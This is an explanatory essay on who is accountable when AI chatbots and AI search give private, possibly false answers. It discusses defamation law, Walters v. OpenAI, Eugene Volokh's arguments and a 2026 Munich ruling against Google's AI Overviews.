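# Private AI answers to millions of people and public accountability for what they say

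## What changes when every reader gets a separate answer

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, and AI search features such as Google's summaries above its search results, write a new reply to each question a user types. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines*, a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, groups the two together as generative AI search. Both are answer services, and they normally produce a private answer, which only the person who asked sees. Newspapers, books and broadcasts give everyone in the audience the same words, and much of the law and practice that holds public speech to account developed around them. Lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about how much of that accountability applies to private answers.

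In May 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of an American website about firearms, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT instead described a case in which Mark Walters, supposedly the foundation's treasurer, was accused of embezzling its money. Walters is a real person, a radio host in Georgia, but he had never been the foundation's treasurer, and the actual lawsuit did not mention him. Riehl had the real complaint, worked out that the summary was false, and did not publish it.

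Only Riehl was in a position to notice that the reply was false. Walters could not have come across it himself, because it existed only in Riehl's account and on the servers of OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. OpenAI had the text among an enormous number of other exchanges, with nothing to mark it as false. No competing journalist had seen it. Walters did find out, and sued, but he could only have heard about it through Riehl. A user without the court papers might have believed the summary and thought less of Walters for years, without either of them learning of the error.

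### What a shared text made possible

If a newspaper had printed the same accusation, Walters or anyone who knew him could have bought a copy and read it. A competing paper, with a commercial motive to embarrass a rival, could have read the same page, checked the court file and published a contradiction. The newspaper could then have printed a correction where its subscribers would look for it. Some would have missed it, but the publisher would at least have known which audience had received the error. Libraries and archives would have kept copies showing the wording and date, so a judge would not have had to rely on anyone's memory of the article.

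All of this arose without a statute because many people had the same words. Libel suits, press complaints and broadcasting rules added to it, and they mostly assume that somebody has already noticed the statement and can produce it.

Private speech has always escaped this kind of scrutiny. People defame one another in letters and on the telephone, and usually nobody else finds out. But a gossip reaches a few dozen people, whereas a single company now talks privately with a large part of the world's population.

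The user and the provider often have a copy of a private answer, but the person it describes does not. A user can take a screenshot, as people often do when a reply is funny or alarming. The provider may also store what users asked and what the system replied. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, note that this depends on the provider and the user's settings, and that ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, let users delete chats or turn off the history. Researchers can also lack access to the answers. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by an Irish online-safety educator, mentions a study of young people's chatbot conversations in which the researchers could read what the young people typed but not the replies they got.

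AI Overviews, the summaries on Google's results page, are a partial exception. Someone who searches for her own name may see roughly what a stranger would see, but she cannot count on it, for the reasons that follow.

### Why two users get different answers

Some of the difference between answers is due to chance. A language model builds its reply in small pieces, each about a word long. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Suppose the model is partway through a sentence about the outcome of a man's trial and gives "acquitted" a probability of 92% and "convicted" 8%. Of 100 users who type exactly the same question, about eight will read that he was convicted. Each later word depends on the words before it, so those eight replies may also give a prison term.

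The wording of a question also affects the answer. Someone who asks "Why was he convicted?" instead of "Was he convicted?" presupposes a conviction, and a model may go along with it. People also write longer questions than they used to. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that, according to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, questions in AI Mode, the company's conversational search feature, are about three times as long as traditional searches. The longer a question is, the less likely it is that anyone else has typed the same one.

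The software usually sends the model a good deal of other text along with the user's question. Sampson and Bogen explain that developers attach earlier messages from the conversation, or a summary of them, so that the model can refer back. The same question is therefore part of a different input at the start of a conversation than after an hour of argument about crime.

Stored memory carries details from one conversation to the next. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, an issue brief from the Future of Privacy Forum, collect examples from the providers' announcements. In Meta's example, a user asking for breakfast ideas mentions being vegan, and the assistant can use that fact in later recipe suggestions. OpenAI's ChatGPT draws on both saved memories and recent conversations. Some systems also build a profile from a user's behaviour, which Sampson and Bogen call user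 modelling. They warn that it can be hard to determine which characteristics such a profile has captured, let alone show them to the user.

Account settings such as language, date of birth and location can also be sent with the question, and answers are drawing on more personal data. PPC Land reported that in May 2026 Google expanded the use of personal data in Search to nearly 200 countries. Two months later, Pichai (2026) listed "personal intelligence" in *Q2 2026 earnings call* among the capabilities Google was still adding to Search.

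An answer also depends on when someone asks the question. A service that searches the web before it replies works from whatever pages the search returns, so an article published at noon can change the answer at one o'clock. Providers also replace their models. Google changed the default model in Search in May 2026, according to PPC Land. In October, it limited free Gemini accounts to the lightest of three models, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Two people who ask Gemini the same question at the same time may therefore get replies from different models if only one of them pays.

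### Random variation and tailoring

Tailoring means changing an answer according to what the system knows or infers about the user, which can come from memory, a profile or location. Differences caused by random sampling or by a model update that reaches everybody do not count. The wording of a question is a borderline case. Berrick and Gray observe that every chatbot is personalised in the loose sense that it responds to the prompt, and they distinguish this from tailoring to personal information that the user has given or the system has inferred. When a question reveals the user's age or politics, the prompt itself contains personal information, so the answer may be personalised in both senses.

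To tell whether replies differ at random or because of stored information about the user, a tester has to compare rates across many replies, since a single pair could differ for either reason. Suppose she asks one question many times from a blank account and finds a false statement in 8% of the replies. She then repeats the test from an account that is identical except for a stored note about the user's political party. If the rate is still about 8%, the differences between replies are random. If it rises to 30%, the note has changed the answer.

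Whether an error is random or tailored to the user matters for accountability, because anyone can reproduce a random error by asking often enough, while a tailored one may be visible only to users like the one who received it. The person the error is about can check what the service writes about him, but he will get a version tailored to his own account and history.

Tailoring answers to the reader can still be useful. A vegan has no use for an omelette recipe, and a ten-year-old needs a simpler account of inflation than an economist does.

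### Publication, publicity and three kinds of effect

In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to at least one person other than the person it is about. Publicity means communicating it to the public at large, which some privacy claims require but defamation does not. A letter accusing a man of theft, sent to a single employer, is a publication but not publicity.

ChatGPT's summary reached one person other than Walters. Courts have long accepted a single recipient as enough for publication, though lawyers dispute whether a reply that a user requested from a machine counts. The summary certainly was not publicity. If Walters had typed the question himself and shown the reply to no one, there would have been no publication either. The case is harder when thousands of users, each asking alone, receive the same false sentence about the same person. Each reply might be a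 publication to one reader, but it is much less clear whether the replies add up to publicity, because that concept developed around statements that an audience receives together.

Some errors in AI answers, such as false accusations, concern a named person who would complain if he knew. Others, such as a wrong drug dose or polling date, name nobody, so only the user has a reason to object. She asked because she did not know the answer, and she may not find out it was wrong until the advice fails her.

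Influence on opinion is hard to see when each reader gets a separate answer. Every sentence in an answer about immigration or a tax proposal can be accurate while the choice of facts pushes the reader one way. No single reply contains an error to correct, and the slant becomes visible only when somebody compares many replies. Defamation law deals with errors about people and offers almost no remedy for this kind of influence.

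### How many people ask

By their companies' own counts, the largest services each have more than a billion users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. Rijo reports that the Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier. AI Overviews had reached more than 2.5 billion people by May, according to Fortune (2026). These figures cannot be added together because many people use several services. The market is also concentrated. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT handled 50% of US prompts across seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini another 30%.

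Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, published on 24 November 2026, provides independent survey evidence for the United Kingdom. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports from the survey that 81% of children and 64% of adults had used chatbots in the previous six months, and that 35% of the children who use them do so daily. Telecompaper applies the 81% to children aged 11 to 17, while Children of the Digital Age applies it to internet users aged 8 to 17, from a survey of 2,004 children and their parents. Among the children who used chatbots, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to.

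Adults increasingly ask AI services the kinds of questions that newspapers and broadcasters used to answer. One in five UK adults now uses AI tools to keep up with the news, according to Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026). Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a survey by Uswitch, a price-comparison service, in which 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. Among AI users, 23% said incorrect advice had caused them a real problem. This commercial survey is weaker evidence than Ofcom's, but if the 18% is even roughly right, millions of people have acted on an answer that nobody else had checked.

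A hypothetical calculation shows what such numbers do to a small error rate. The rate here is invented and describes no real service. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a false statement about somebody:

1,000,000,000 answers × 1/10,000 = 100,000 false answers

If each of OpenAI's weekly users received only one answer a week, the service would pass a billion answers in six days. If 100,000 answers were false, each might be seen by only one person. A newspaper that prints one false sentence in 100,000 copies reaches as many readers, but it has made a single mistake that all of them could see.

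To the person described, the same rate looks tiny. If 1,000 strangers a year ask about a particular teacher, the expected number of false answers about her is one per decade. She has little reason to check, and if she does, she will almost certainly find nothing. An outside tester would need to ask thousands of questions to have a good chance of finding even one false answer about her. But real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. If the teacher shares her name with a convicted fraudster, the service might confuse the two in one answer out of five. Then 200 of the 1,000 strangers would each read, in a private answer, that she is a criminal.

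### Four views

Views on this problem fall roughly into four camps. Some people hold that defamation law already covers private answers, since a false statement to one other person has always been enough for a claim. Others say that a chatbot's answer to its own user is not a publication at all, because the user is working with a tool and knows he must check its output before relying on it or repeating it. A third group argues that private answers fall outside rules written for shared media, so legislators need to create new duties. The UK's Online Safety Act is an example. Ofcom explained in guidance that the act did not cover a chatbot that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, did not search multiple websites or databases, and could not generate pornography. By August 2026, according to Advanced Television, the government was moving to bring chatbots within the act. A fourth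 group would leave the matter to competition, arguing that users can put the same question to a rival service and abandon one that misleads them.

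## The case that defamation law already covers private answers

In March 2023 Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about several people in the news. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, one reply attributed a guilty plea for wire fraud to a public figure whom Volokh calls only R.R. in his article. It supported the accusation with a made-up Reuters quotation. Other replies falsely stated that several law professors had been accused of sexual harassment. Volokh may have been the only person to read these replies. *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) argues that people in R.R.'s position can still sue OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

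To win a defamation claim in the United States, a plaintiff must show that a statement about him was false and harmful to his reputation, that the defendant communicated it to someone else, and that the defendant was at fault. Volokh argues that a chatbot's reply can meet all of these requirements under existing rules, so no legislature has to act first.

### One recipient is enough

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts when deciding what counts as communication to someone else. It is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Section 577 defines publication as communication "intentionally or by a negligent act to one other than the person defamed". The definition does not mention audience size or number of copies.

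Volokh's *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, lists one-to-one statements that defamation law has always covered: a personal letter, a note on a former employee's job record, an accusation over the telephone. For the letter and the call, he cites two illustrations in the Restatement, which are model cases, not decided ones. The draft he posted leaves the citation for the job record blank. But decided cases support the same conclusion. In Ostrowe v. Lee (1931), the defendant dictated a letter accusing the plaintiff of larceny and mailed it to the plaintiff. The stenographer was the only third person who had seen the words, and New York's highest court held that the dictation was a publication.

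The phrase about a negligent act concerns how the words reached a reader, not whether anyone knew they were false. A man who keeps an accusing note in his desk has not published it if a colleague unexpectedly finds it, but he has if he carelessly leaves it where people will see it. A chatbot company looks more like someone who mails a letter than like the man with the desk, because it built its service to send replies to users, even though no employee reads them first.

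Some people have objected that AI replies are not published, since each goes to one person and may differ from what the next person gets. Volokh answers that letters and telephone calls also go to one person, and defamation law covers those. This makes sense because the harm to a reputation depends on who believes the statement. An accusation in a letter to an employer about to hire a woman can keep her from getting the job, while the same accusation in a newspaper may do her little harm if it is printed in a town where nobody has heard of her.

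### Privacy claims that need publicity

Two related claims in American law do depend on the size of the audience. False light lets a person sue over a false statement that would distress a reasonable person, such as an invented account of how his child died, even if it doesn't harm his reputation. Disclosure of private facts covers true statements, such as those about someone's medical or sexual history. Both claims require publicity, and one reply to one user falls well short of that. Under the Restatement, a statement meets the requirement if it reaches so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge.

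Volokh suggests that many separate replies might together reach the threshold for publicity. People also read a web page one at a time, perhaps weeks apart, and he would still say that its author had given the contents publicity. He also points to US copyright law, under which a performance can be public even if people receive it in separate places and at different times. The comparison is most convincing when users get much the same text. If an answer service told 200 people, each asking alone, the same invented story about a teacher's illness, a court could plausibly treat it as one statement with 200 readers. The comparison is less convincing for rare errors that differ each time. The teacher would also need evidence of what the other users had read, whereas anyone can open a web page.

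Losing the claim for disclosure of private facts may not matter much. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, language models learn largely from public sources, so they are unlikely to contain secrets, and a detail that a model makes up is not a private fact. Losing the false light claim matters more, although some states do not recognise it at all.

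Defamation and both privacy claims don't cover errors that aren't about a particular person. Volokh considers inaccurate medical information and finds the law unclear. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), a federal appeals court rejected, partly on free-speech grounds, a claim against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly gave misleading information about the deadliest species. A user who takes the wrong dose of a drug on a chatbot's advice may therefore have no claim, even if someone the chatbot falsely accuses of fraud would have one.

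### Whose words they are

A defamation claim also needs a speaker. A user who types a neutral question hasn't accused anyone, and people can't sue a language model, so the speaker would have to be the company that runs it.

The main obstacle to suing the company in the United States is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. It bars courts from treating an online service provider as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If a man posts a lie about his neighbour on a social network, she can sue him but not the network.

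Volokh's reading in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* centers on the word "another". The statute counts as a content provider anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose program turns innocent text into an accusation of fraud is at least partly responsible for the accusation, so it is the company's own information rather than another provider's. Volokh cites Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), where a federal appeals court denied protection to online services that materially contribute to what makes the content unlawful. If no source accused R.R. of anything, the program meets that test because it contributed the whole accusation.

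One objection is that a language model only rearranges other people's words. Volokh accepts that its output derives from them in some measure, but adds that the same is true of human writing. Courts have protected people who repost a whole passage from the internet. A blogger who assembled a new accusation from single words on a hundred web pages would have no such protection.

Section 230 also works on the assumption that there is someone else to sue. When it protects the social network, the neighbour still has a claim against the man who wrote the post, though he may be hard to find or have no money. If it protected a company from claims over text its own program wrote, she would have no claim against anyone.

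Volokh makes an exception for programs that accurately restate a source, which may still be protected from liability even if they use different words. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a federal appeals court held that Google was not liable for reproducing allegedly defamatory text from other people's pages in its search results. The exception could matter a good deal for services that search the web before they reply. If a local newspaper wrongly reports a conviction and an AI summary repeats the report faithfully, the injured person may have to sue the newspaper rather than the AI company.

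An article in the journal of the James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, would extend the shield much further. It argues that language models "remixing and predicting speech" would probably count as computer services and not as content providers. That position is easier to defend for a faithful summary than for a guilty plea that no source mentioned, because the statute counts anyone who developed the information, even in part, as a content provider.

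The decisions that Volokh cites concern conventional internet services, so they support him only by analogy. The Georgia trial court that rejected Walters's suit against OpenAI in 2025 did not base its decision on Section 230. In *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion of the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, Volokh and Bambauer (2026) again maintain that the statute does not protect AI-generated text.

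### Free speech, warnings and fault

The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech does not rule out these claims. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output probably has much the same protection as human writing, subject to the usual exceptions, including defamation. He also argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a company does not escape liability by warning users that replies may contain errors.

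Fault is harder to establish, since no employee chose the words. R.R. is a public figure, so he would have to prove actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Volokh argues that once R.R. has told the company that the guilty plea was invented, the company knows the statement is false and may be liable if it then refuses to block the accusation. A private individual can usually rely on negligence instead, and might argue that the company designed its product carelessly, for instance by leaving out code to check whether a quotation really came from Reuters. Volokh concedes that such claims could be costly, because judges and juries without technical training would have to decide which designs were feasible, though they already do this for cars and medicines.

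### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has now decided who is speaking in an AI Overview, under different law but partly for the same reasons. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I granted two publishers an interim injunction against Google (LG München I, 2026). One is a publishing house with 12 imprints that sells its books and magazines through its online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other is its subsidiary, which publishes mainly on technology and history.

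When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete offered the German word for "scam" as the next search term. On 20 January 2026, a search for that combination returned an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the company lured customers into subscription traps, demanded money from people who had already paid, and changed its name to make itself harder to identify. It also included advice not to pay unjustified demands. A search six days later produced a different text with a new allegation about unexpected bills for "premium gold packages" after telephone calls.

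Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source listed for the overviews was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter on 2 February and demanded a binding promise to stop. Google replied by email the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and referred them to an online form. They resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February the search still produced a largely similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court found that even after these complaints, Google had not checked the overview against its source pages.

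German law distinguishes between causing an infringement directly and contributing to someone else's. Google argued that it was at most a contributor, because a search engine only displays other people's information. On that view it had to act only after learning of an obvious violation, and it denied that the publishers' complaints had shown one.

The court held instead that the overviews were Google's own statements. The text did more than list search results. It answered the query with a yes, arranged the allegations under headings found on none of the linked pages, and told readers what to do. Above all, it made claims that none of those pages contained, including the connection between the publishers and the other companies. Because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms, the court held it responsible for the result. In *Who Speaks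 When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but this theory of liability as unusual.

Both sides had cited a 2018 decision in which the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, limited the liability of search engines for the pages they link to. That court reasoned that people cannot use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that an operator cannot be expected to check strangers' pages in advance. The Munich judges found that neither point applied to AI Overviews, because Google can compare its own summary with the pages it used, and people can find what they need through the links alone. The judges also distinguished a 2013 decision on autocomplete, which suggests queries rather than answering them. They also found that Google could not use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to companies that only store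 content for others.

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can follow the links to check it. The court compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. A publisher is liable for a false front-page statement that is complete in itself, even if readers could learn more from the article inside. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

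The court was also concerned, as Volokh is, that the injured party might have nobody to sue. The publishers had no claim against the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, people could have no effective remedy when it took some investigation to show that a statement was unlawful. The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained.

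The Munich judges and Volokh disagree about free speech protection for AI output. The judges gave Google's freedom of expression little weight because, they reasoned, the text came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. They treated the feature mainly as part of Google's business. Volokh agrees in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that AI programs do not engage in self-expression, but he would protect their output as fully as the New York Times's.

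Google also cited bad customer reviews to defend what the overviews said. The court found that the reviews complained about poor service and the handling of subscriptions and orders, not about customers subscribing unknowingly. It also found that anonymous reviews did not prove any claim true. The court classed the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a statement of fact. But it banned the opinion too, because it rested mainly on the false connection with the other companies.

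Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaks the injunction. The overviews had changed by the time of the judgment, and a newer version included a warning not to confuse the publishers with the other business. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had given no binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

The publishers lost on two points. The claim that they worked with a certain debt-collection firm was not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and they had not shown that it was false. The court also refused to ban the claim that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts, because it did not find that claim in either overview. But the first screenshot in LG München I appears to end with almost exactly those words.

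The court did not ask how many people had seen the overviews, which fits the one-recipient rule. In other respects the ruling gives Volokh only limited support. An injunction of this kind does not require fault, so the publishers did not have to prove that Google had been careless. Google also had to show that factual claims were true if they could seriously damage the publishers' reputation. An American plaintiff who wants damages usually has to prove both falsity and fault.

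### How far the ruling reaches

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled for Google in a case about AI Overviews and AI Mode. A perfume company had objected that both features named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not used the trademarks itself. In the court's view, Google did not steer the content of the answers or give the impression that they were part of its own commercial communication, and had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

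German law firms disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) says the courts took markedly different views of what a search operator does, and that the Berlin approach is closer to how AI-assisted search works in practice. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings do not necessarily conflict, which seems the better reading. The question in trademark law is whether Google used the brands to promote its own business, and users know that Google does not sell perfume. The Berlin answers also stayed largely within the search results, while the Munich overviews invented a connection. Volokh similarly distinguishes composing an accusation from accurately summarising one.

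The Munich court's reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a chatbot that answers without linking to any page, since it displays no third party's content. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could respond by removing AI Overviews in Germany, whereas a chatbot company could not remove generated answers without closing the whole service. Some companies might leave any country that adopted the Munich court's reasoning. Google raised a related worry about AI in search at the hearing, but the court found that it had offered no evidence that liability would make such features impossible.

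Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal, and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the appeal by early December. The appeal can go no further than the Higher Regional Court in Munich, because German procedure does not let interim injunction cases reach the Federal Court of Justice. The Federal Court of Justice could rule on AI Overviews only through full proceedings, in this dispute or another.

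### Learning that there is a claim

The publishers knew what Google was showing people. Google's autocomplete had suggested the search, and similar accusations appeared on three dates within three weeks. To prove what the overviews contained, the publishers produced emails with the text attached and a printout of the results page. Google disputed that the overviews had appeared, but the court accepted the evidence.

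Few people will find the evidence so easily. As LG Berlin II noted, nobody can be sure of getting the same answer from Google's system twice. R.R. could not have known about the invented guilty plea unless Volokh or another user told him. Volokh's solution to the problem of fault also depends on R.R. being told, since he cannot notify a company about an accusation he has never heard of.

The one-recipient rule has always had the weakness that the person defamed may never find out what was said. A former employee may have a good claim over a false note on his job record, but if a new employer reads the note and turns him down, he may learn only that he did not get the job. The same would happen if the employer had asked a chatbot about him.

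## The case that a chatbot's answer to its user is not a publication

The one-recipient rule helps Mark Walters only if Fred Riehl, the editor who received ChatGPT's false account of an embezzlement suit, counts as a recipient. When Walters sued, OpenAI first responded that Riehl does not. Its motion to dismiss described ChatGPT as "a private drafting tool" (OpenAI, 2023). On this view, Riehl was using software to write something, and an author does not publish a draft by reading it himself.

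People who use a chatbot to write letters are using it much like a word processor. If a man types an accusation against his neighbour into a word processor, the software company has told him nothing about the neighbour, because he supplied the accusation himself. Nobody else has seen it, and if he later sends the letter, he is the one who publishes it.

### The drafting-tool defence

OpenAI based the argument on its terms of use, which Riehl had accepted. Under those terms, he owned the output, was responsible for it and had to check its accuracy. Anyone who published such text was supposed to add a notice that a human author had revised it and took "ultimate responsibility" for it. OpenAI concluded that the words about Walters had gone only to Riehl, their owner and author, and so had never reached a third party.

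The company also relied on a Georgia rule that a statement made inside a company or association is not a publication if it reaches only people whose duties give them a reason to receive it. In Murray v. ILG Technologies (2020), a federal appeals court applied this rule to software. Applicants to the Georgia bar had sued a software maker, claiming that its program wrongly reported that they had failed the exam. The court held that the results the program delivered to the bar were either not publications or fell within the exception for internal communications.

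When the case moved to state court, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) put more of the blame on Riehl. The company said he had deliberately misused ChatGPT by pressing for a summary after it replied that it could not open the document. The company also said he had then spread the accusation himself, to Walters and to Alan Gottlieb, the head of the Second Amendment Foundation, neither of whom believed it.

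Owning a text doesn't determine who communicated its contents. A woman who hires a private detective may own his report and may have promised to keep it to herself. If he invents an affair between her husband and a colleague, he has still told her something false about the colleague.

American courts have held a company liable for a confidential report of this kind. In Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders (1985), a credit-reporting agency wrongly told five subscribers that a construction company had filed for bankruptcy. The subscribers had agreed not to pass the report on, but the US Supreme Court upheld an award of damages. Walters (2025) cited the case in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* on a different point, about matters of public concern. The case counts at least as strongly against the claim that a private report to a customer is not a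 publication.

Murray supports OpenAI's position less than it seems to. The bar used the program to mark its own exam, and the results were its own decisions about its applicants. Riehl had made no decision about Walters. He supplied a web address, and ChatGPT supplied both the name and the crime. This also weakens the argument that he provoked the falsehood. A user who asks for a short story about a bribe-taking senator is asking for fiction, but Riehl, however stubborn, was asking for a summary of a real document.

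The defence is weakest when a user acts on an answer without repeating it. An employer who asks a chatbot about an applicant and rejects her because of a false accusation in the answer has published nothing. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) notes that a customer who believes a false answer and takes his business elsewhere is not liable in defamation either. If the provider hasn't published the accusation, the applicant has nobody to sue, even though she never accepted the terms of use that made the user responsible.

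### Walters v. OpenAI

Riehl knew more about the lawsuit than most users would. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he sat on the foundation's board and had been friends with Walters for more than ten years. On 3 May 2023 he received a press release about the suit with a link to the complaint. He had been using ChatGPT since January and had seen it produce what he called "flat-out fictional" replies.

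Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Then he started a new conversation and gave only the web address. A second later, ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents, and advised him to consult a lawyer. Riehl entered the address again and got a summary in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled the foundation's money. When he asked once more, the reply named the defendant as Mark Walters. Brown and Hummel (2024) report in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* that ChatGPT also supplied the complete text of the invented complaint on request.

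Riehl had seen several warnings. Before entering the site, he had to click past a notice that the system might generate incorrect or misleading information. A line under the text box warned of inaccurate information "about people, places, or facts". When he asked about news coverage of the case, a reply stated that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. But other replies contradicted the warnings. One stated that ChatGPT could read the document after all, and a later one described the document as "a genuine legal complaint".

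Riehl looked up the case number in the reply and found that it belonged to an unrelated case. He found nothing online about Walters and embezzlement. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was completely made up. The next day Riehl and Walters each typed in the original prompts again. They got two different invented lawsuits, neither of which mentioned Walters.

Walters sued in Gwinnett County, Georgia, on 5 June 2023. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, which sent it back. In November, OpenAI asked the state court to dismiss it, and Judge Tracie Cason refused in January 2024. Her one-page *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (Cason, 2024) gives no reasons. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* presumes that she agreed with much of Walters's response to the motion. Even so, the order establishes little about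 publication, because refusing to dismiss a claim means only that it might succeed if the plaintiff proves his facts.

Lawyers then questioned Walters, Riehl and Gottlieb under oath. Part of the court record stayed sealed until April 2025, when Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) opened it at the request of a New York University law clinic. Neither side objected.

### The judgment of May 2025

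On 19 May 2025 Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on three grounds, each enough to end the case: the meaning of the reply, fault and damages. None was that the reply had not been published. OpenAI had left that argument out of its final brief, in which it maintained that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog". Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented OpenAI, attributes the win to the same three grounds. The ruling therefore does not support the view that a private answer is not a publication.

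Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the reply as fact. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) explains that Cason relied on the repeated warnings and on contradictions and other red flags in the conversation. She also found that Riehl had not believed the accusation and had confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

The finding about whether Riehl believed the accusation looks like the weakest part of the judgment. Walters quoted testimony in which Riehl called the accusation "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl also said he did not know the story was false until he spoke to Gottlieb. This testimony supported Walters, who was resisting the motion, and a judge who decides a case without a trial has to read the evidence in favour of that side.

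Walters had a much weaker case on fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent facts. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, Cason answered that this argument would make developers liable for every error, however much care they took. She also classed Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice to win. OpenAI's expert had described its efforts to prevent errors as industry-leading, and Walters had not tried to rebut him. Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI, as the dominant company, more or less sets the industry standard and will probably always meet it.

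Walters also had no damages to recover. He had admitted under oath that the reply had not harmed him, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He thought a request would have been pointless because the only reader already knew the truth and OpenAI could not use a later conversation to retract what ChatGPT had written in an earlier one. That may be too pessimistic, since a provider that stores conversations could write to the user concerned, whereas a newspaper cannot write to someone who bought a single copy.

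Lambert doubts that these facts will recur. He lists questions the ruling leaves open, including what happens when the reader believes the answer or the plaintiff can prove a financial loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges both. It claims customers dropped it after Google's AI falsely stated that the state attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. Cason's ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and a Delaware court has since distinguished it.

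### Whether a general warning is enough

The part of the judgment about warnings matters most for other cases because OpenAI warns every user. Goldman's blog observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is no point in bringing this kind of lawsuit.

The Volokh Conspiracy argues that a warning about errors does not protect a provider, either as a contract or as part of the message. A contract can at most waive the user's own right to sue, and the person defamed never agreed to it. Nor is a warning in the message enough, since a newspaper that calls a man a child molester cannot escape liability by printing on its front page that it sometimes publishes inaccurate information.

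Readers also learn very little from a general warning, since it appears under true and false answers alike. Suppose that 95 of every 100 accusations in a service's answers are true. A landlord who takes the warning seriously should still think that an accusation against a prospective tenant is probably true, and he may well choose someone else. OpenAI's argument requires him not to read the accusation as a statement of fact.

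A warning about a particular answer can give the user more reason to doubt it than a general disclaimer does. ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the document gave Riehl a specific reason to distrust the summary that followed, which makes the judgment easier to defend on its facts. But that model had no internet access, and a service that searches the web and links to its sources gives the user much less reason for doubt.

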